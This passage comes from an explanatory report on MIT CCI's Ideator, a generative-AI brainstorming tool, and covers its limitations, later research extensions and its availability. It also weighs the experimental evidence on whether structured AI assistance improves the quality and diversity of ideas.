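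The practice leaders supplied information that an idea generator cannot be relied on to provide, particularly one that invents its cases. They said, for example, that many employers know their workers' skills but not their preferences or long-term goals, and that collecting more personal data would raise privacy concerns, especially in the European Union. They also knew how one of the team's own ideas, relaxing degree requirements, had worked in practice. Some employers that tried it attracted many more candidates, but had so much more screening to do that it was unclear whether the change had been worthwhile. Users have good reason to plan on taking the Ideator's results to people who know the field, as this team did.

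After the workshops, the team simplified the question again and asked how software tools and organisational practices could match employers who need workers to people who want to work.

CCI's larger aim for the project was to build a prototype of an "idea-generating machine". MIT professor David Rand coined the phrase for a group of people and computers that uses systematic methods to create and evaluate ideas about complex problems. The machine would work on any subject, with job matching as its first test. When the white paper appeared, the team had defined the problem and run small pilot experiments on generating and rating solutions. It still hoped to run a large experiment with hundreds of Accenture staff and to develop the best ideas until clients could use them. CCI's website now describes the project in the past tense and lists no publication from it after the white paper. Going by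 the public record, the project produced a better question and some preliminary data, but no new system for matching workers with jobs.

### Limits of the 2023 design

The idea-generating machine was supposed to evaluate ideas as well as create them, but the 2023 Ideator could barely evaluate them. Rick and colleagues acknowledge that its moves cover only divergence. The thumbs and bookmarks record what one user likes, which helps that user find an idea again, but they don't show its cost or whether anyone would accept it. The researchers proposed letting groups share their ratings and using past ratings to recommend ideas for new problems. Until a tool does more, users have to choose among the ideas with the same exercises they would use after a workshop.

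The Ideator shows its output in a single thread, with each new round of ideas below the last. A user can run a move on an earlier result, but cannot place two lines of thought side by side or drag related ideas into a cluster, as people do with sticky notes. Some professionals who tried the tool wanted to do this. Copying the bookmarked ideas to an online whiteboard is worthwhile for anything beyond a quick session.

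Another weakness is that the ideas stay close to the problem as the user typed it. One professional complained that the tool kept suggesting ways to make a process more efficient when the real answer lay in an earlier part of the work. Zoom Out is meant to deal with this, but one step outwards was not enough. The user can take a broader statement from the results, enter it as a new problem and run Explore Problem again. However, people who have fixed on the wrong problem usually don't suspect that their first statement was too narrow, so they are unlikely to try this.

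### Recommending the next move

Two later theses addressed some of these difficulties. Papacica (2024), in *A Recommendation System for Ideation*, built a system for the Ideator that suggests which move to try next. A machine-learning component first estimates the "scope" of the user's statement, which presumably means how broad or narrow it is. Fixed rules then select a move based on that scope. For example, a rule might select Zoom In for a very broad statement and Zoom Out for a very narrow one.

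This should help beginners, who face a long list of moves when they open More Choices. It could also help the professional with the upstream problem, if the system recognised the statement as too narrow. However, a statement can have the right scope and still be about the wrong thing.

*Ideator Explorer* (Wen, 2025) replaces the single thread with a branching diagram. Each idea can lead to several others, so the user can follow parallel lines of thought and look for connections between them. Wen, who had also worked on the original Ideator, found in early user studies that people preferred the diagram to a chat for keeping their ideas organised. Showing all the candidates together makes it easier to choose between them, but the user still has to judge which are best.

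### Availability in 2026

In August 2026, the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence's *Generative AI and Collective Intelligence* page still linked to the Ideator. According to the page, CCI was slowly admitting testers from a waitlist, and testers had created more than 10,000 ideas. The tool therefore still appears to exist, but new users may not get access the same day. The description may be old, since the newest publication on the page dates from December 2024. CCI's *Robert Laubacher* page gives the same date for the Ideator paper but lists other work from as late as March 2026. CCI's description of the tool doesn't mention Papacica's recommendations or Wen's diagram, so the tool may not include them.

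The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence (CCI) says the Ideator uses OpenAI's large language models but doesn't specify the current version. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and its output is a poor guide to what the same prompts would produce today. CCI designed the middle layer to work with other models, including GPT-4, but it would have to repeat the fine-tuning on its 1,600 cases for each new model. Anyone considering the tool for an organisation should ask CCI which model it runs on and whether the Groupify and Cognify moves still rely on fine-tuning.

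People who cannot get access can reproduce much of the Ideator with a current chatbot. They can enter a problem, ask Reflect's two questions and then work through the six moves in the primer, asking for several ideas each time. They wouldn't have the Ideator's buttons or fine-tuned model, but a chatbot that searches the web can look for real precedents and link to them, so users can check whether the companies mentioned exist.

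## Judging whether the Ideator improves ideas

A group that uses the Ideator will almost always end the session with more ideas, but finding out whether the ideas are better requires an experiment. Everyone in it should work on the same problem, because some problems are easier to be inventive about than others. The experimenter should assign people to tools at random, and the raters should not know where each idea came from.

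Comparing Ideator users with people working alone shows whether the tool helps. Only a comparison with people using an ordinary chatbot can show whether CCI's scaffolding adds anything to the underlying language model. The experiment should also include ideas the Ideator generates without a person. If these score as well as the ideas people develop with it, the people are adding nothing the raters can detect.

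An experimenter can also give each person both tools. In *FlexMind* (2025), a test of a different structured tool, 20 design and engineering professionals worked on one problem with that tool and on another with ChatGPT. This design takes fewer participants, but someone who starts with the structured tool may keep using its methods with the chatbot.

Hiding the source of an idea is hard because language models have a recognisable and often persuasive way of writing. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) compared students' product ideas with ideas from GPT-4 and found that potential customers were keener to buy the AI's products. To check whether the writing style explained this, they had AI rewrite the students' ideas in its own style, which made no meaningful difference to people's willingness to buy. A test of the Ideator would benefit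 from the same check.

### Early reactions and the pilots

CCI's first evaluation had none of these features. In 2023 Rick and colleagues held online sessions of about 45 minutes with 40 professionals from consulting, IT services, pharmaceuticals and universities, most of whom had at least ten years' experience. A researcher explained the Ideator, and each participant then proposed a problem and thought aloud as the ideas appeared.

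Most participants liked the Ideator. One, who often worked alone on innovation projects, said it produced in five minutes what a small workshop would have produced after perhaps a day of organising. Others thought it would help their teams get to know a client's field faster. The participants knew the work well, so their opinions are some evidence of the tool's value. But they were comparing it with workshops they remembered and speaking to a member of the research team, and nobody rated the ideas. Like Takeda's surveys of its fellows, the sessions measured enthusiasm. Rick and colleagues called the study formative, meaning they ran it to improve the design, and it gave them useful complaints about the interface.

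The two pilots that CCI ran in late 2023 were closer to a real test. One was on Prolific, a platform that supplies participants for online studies, and the other was with about 100 members of Accenture's Talent and Organization practice. Some participants proposed ways to match employers with workers. Others rated the proposals from 1 ("not at all innovative") to 5 ("extremely innovative"), where innovative meant both creative and useful. A single rating for both qualities loses information, because a 3 could describe an original but impractical idea or a useful but familiar one.

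Laubacher and colleagues give no scores, but they say the results partly confirmed the team's belief in generative AI and the Ideator. The results were not statistically significant on all dimensions, which they attribute to the small samples.

The samples were small for this purpose. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, calculated that their own experiment needed about 78 people per group to reliably detect a difference of half a standard deviation. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. Some of the 100 Accenture staff were raters. Even if all 100 had written proposals, and CCI had divided them equally between working alone, using ChatGPT and using the Ideator, each group would have had only about 33 people.

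The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence (CCI) hoped to run a larger experiment with Accenture that would have included those three groups plus the Ideator alone, allowing every comparison a fair test needs. It would also have used experienced consultants, the sort of people a corporate buyer cares about. CCI's page about generative AI lists no results from the experiment.

### The 2024 experiment

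The best evidence for the Ideator comes from an experiment by Heyman, Rick and colleagues (2024). According to their abstract, people using the Ideator generated significantly more innovative ideas than people using ChatGPT or people working alone. They presented the paper, subtitled *How Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration Can Increase Creativity*, at the ACM Collective Intelligence Conference in June 2024, and a version appeared in the journal *Collective Intelligence* that December.

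The comparison with ChatGPT matters most because it answers the objection that any language model would have done as well. Its result also fits CCI's argument for scaffolding.

However, "significantly" means only that chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. With enough participants, even a trivial difference can be significant. Heyman and colleagues also conclude that scaffolding can "substantially" enhance the benefits of language models, but the abstract includes no figures to support this claim about size. Anyone using the result to justify buying or building such a tool should check the full paper for the size of the difference between the groups, the number of participants and who the raters were.

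The developers tested their own tool. Ten of the paper's eleven authors also wrote the 2023 paper that introduced the Ideator. This is normal in software research and doesn't make the result wrong, but developers make many small choices, such as the problem and the instructions, and they know best which problems suit their tool. For instance, a problem about organising people would favour a tool with a checklist of kinds of group. A replication by another team, on a problem that CCI did not choose, would be stronger evidence than a second study by CCI.

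The experiment also compared the Ideator as a whole with ChatGPT as a whole, so the difference could have come from the prompts, the fine-tuning, the interface or even the number of ideas on the screen. Somebody who sees eleven suggestions has more to choose from than somebody who asks a chatbot one question. If the prompts were responsible, anyone could copy them into a chatbot for free, whereas the fine-tuned model is available only from CCI. To separate these effects, an experimenter could give one group ChatGPT with the six moves on a sheet of paper, and another group the Ideator's interface with an ordinary model behind it.

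The abstract reports no result for the Ideator alone, which is a serious omission because a language model can do well without human help. In the study by Terwiesch and colleagues, GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to rank in the top tenth. Participants with the Ideator might have scored well just by copying its best suggestion. That would be a success for the tool, but not for the collaboration between people and computers that CCI wants to promote.

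Innovativeness ratings also don't directly measure whether ideas succeed in use. An organisation seldom carries out more than one or two ideas from a session, so it should care more about the best ideas than the average. Suppose one tool produces ideas that all score 3, and another produces equal numbers of 1s and 5s. Both average 3, but the second is far more useful to a team that can tell a 5 from a 1. There is little research on that skill. *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (Li, Padilla and colleagues, 2025) examined 61 studies and found that people mostly used language models to generate and refine ideas, and much less to choose among many.

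Finally, this comparison used a version of ChatGPT from the first half of 2024 or earlier, and chatbots have improved a lot since then. A better model might need less scaffolding because it can do more with a vague request. But the scaffolding might still be useful if the difficulty is that people don't think of the right things to ask. Only experiments with newer chatbots can help settle this.

### Structured help against open chat

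The most useful newer experiment is by Maier and colleagues, who have no evident connection with CCI. They asked 486 people in the UK to find new uses for car features such as cameras and sensors. Four people from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated the ideas for originality and usefulness. All the participants with AI used GPT-4.1, so the experiment compared ways of working with a model rather than different models.

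Each participant worked in one of five ways. In the question mode, the AI first offered alternatives inspired by other fields, then asked questions to help the person develop one of them. In the suggestion mode, it offered three alternative ideas and then three ways to elaborate. In the model-led mode, the person wrote up to ten words and the AI turned them into a full idea. A fourth group used an ordinary AI chat, and a fifth worked without AI.

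| Way of working | Idea quality | Diversity of ideas | Sense of ownership (1–7) | Mental workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question mode | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Suggestion mode | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Model-led mode | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Ordinary chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |

People using ordinary chat did no better than people with no AI. People using the question and model-led modes produced significantly better ideas than those with no AI, by 0.36 and 0.55 standard deviations respectively. Maier and colleagues did not compare these two modes directly with ordinary chat, but the results would probably be similar because the chat and no-AI averages are so close. These findings support the general claim that structure helps, and the study used a better model than the Ideator did in 2023.

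It is less encouraging for the Ideator's kind of structure. Most of the Ideator's moves supply finished suggestions, so it seems closest to the suggestion mode, which did not significantly improve quality. Maier and colleagues think that a finished suggestion may fix people's attention on it, while an open question leaves them room to think. The Ideator's Analogize move does resemble the first step of the question mode. It also has Reflect, but Reflect's questions go to the language model instead of the user. An easy improvement would be to let the user answer some of them.

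The model-led mode had the highest quality score, but its users contributed little. In a sample of 20 conversations, 90% of these users accepted the AI's version without developing it further. They also felt less ownership of the result than people in the question mode. This could matter in an organisation, where somebody has to care enough about an idea to carry it out.

A second experiment, with 640 people, used a more commercial task, which was to invent a product for British students that would sell for less than £40. Students rated the ideas. People using the question and model-led modes again produced higher-quality ideas than people working without AI, by about half a standard deviation for each mode, while people using ordinary chat or suggestions again did not. The experiment also added a multi-step model-led version, which did nearly as well.

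The modes ranked differently on the students' willingness to buy. The question mode scored 2.51 and the stepwise model-led mode 2.50, against 2.34 for no AI. But the one-step model-led mode, which had a high quality rating, scored only 2.24. Maier and colleagues write that its higher quality translated into higher purchase intent, but their own figures contradict this. The result shows why a rating for innovativeness cannot be used to measure demand.

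### Whether people and AI do better together

The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence's own earlier research is a reason for caution. In 2022 Malone and five colleagues analysed 79 published results on people working with computers. They divided the performance of each combination by that of a baseline, such as people alone or the computer alone, so a ratio above 1 means that the combination did better. According to the center, the average ratio was about 1, over half of the studies found a decrease, and the best showed an improvement of 36%. Three of the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, published a larger study in 2024, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*.

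The 79 results date from before ChatGPT, and many kinds of work have little in common with generating ideas. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies of creative tasks in a meta-analysis. People with AI help scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on creativity than people without it. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 61% of those without. The gain is modest, and leaving out certain individual studies makes it statistically uncertain.

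The benefit also went mainly to people without special expertise, who gained 0.65 standard deviations. The estimate for business participants was almost exactly zero, with a wide margin of error. If the same holds for the Ideator, a good result with online volunteers would not apply to Accenture's consultants, which is another reason to regret the missing experiment. But the gain was largest for product ideas, at 0.74, so we can't assume the average applies to every task.

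Some of this variation may come from how people use the tools. MIT Sloan reports that in a field experiment with 250 employees, access to ChatGPT made people more creative only if they tended to monitor their own thinking and adjust their approach. Franklin's *The secret to continuous creativity with gen AI* describes research at Rice University's business school in which most participants used AI as little more than a source of ideas, and their joint creativity with it did not rise over time unless they changed how they interacted with it. The Ideator could help by prompting people to reconsider the problem before looking for solutions, but it could equally encourage them to keep clicking for another batch of ideas. No published trial of the Ideator has run long enough to show which happens.

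### Whether the ideas become more alike

A tool can improve each person's ideas and still leave an organisation worse off if everybody ends up with the same ones. This matters especially for Supermind Design, which relies on producing many different possibilities before choosing.

Holzner and colleagues pooled the evidence and found that ideas from people with AI help were less diverse by 0.86 standard deviations, a much larger effect than the gain in creativity. But the estimate comes from only six comparisons in four studies. In one of those studies, a story-writing experiment with 293 participants, help from GPT-4 made the stories more creative and more similar to one another.

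*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), from the University of Michigan, found instead that exposure to AI ideas led to more diversity. More than 800 people from over 40 countries saw example ideas, some from ChatGPT and some from earlier participants, and then thought of their own. The researchers showed these new ideas to later participants in the same condition, much as ideas spread in ordinary life. Holzner and colleagues included this experiment in their comparison of AI with people but left its important contrary result out of their estimate for diversity. The two findings may be compatible, since someone who asks AI for help with a story can build directly on its answer, whereas the Michigan participants had to come up with an idea of their own after seeing the examples.

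Some of the similarity in people's ideas may also come from their prompts. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* notes that participants in a study of brainstorming with ChatGPT often typed similar ones. The Ideator sends every user's problem through the same prompts, which should make colleagues' results more alike. But those prompts approach the problem from many angles, as a market, a democracy or an act of remembering, and few people would try all of these in a chat, so the Ideator could also make results more varied. An experiment could easily settle this by measuring how much different Ideator users' ideas vary.

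Several methods can recover some of the lost variety. Terwiesch and colleagues found that newer models gave more diverse ideas than older ones, though still less diverse than people's. Combining ideas from several companies' models helped, as did giving the model different personas or design constraints. Generating more ideas also helped. As the number of AI ideas rose from 100 to 1,000, they covered almost as wide a range as human ideas. Having people identify unmet needs and AI propose the solutions worked particularly well. A team could do this with the Ideator by having each member write a separate problem statement before anyone opens the tool.

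Users don't always want more variety, though. CCI tested another of its tools, DesignAID, with 87 designers recruited online. DesignAID uses a language model to produce a range of ideas in words and then turns them into pictures. The designers found these pictures more inspiring, enjoyable and useful than the results of an image search on Pinterest. But when CCI made the ideas highly diverse, the designers found the generated pictures only somewhat more inspiring and no more enjoyable or useful, and they rated the image search results lower on all three measures. The designers were rating their own experience, so the study can't show whether the diverse material led to better designs. People may dislike material far from what they had in mind even when it would help them, which is a problem for any tool that lets users judge its ideas with a thumbs-up.
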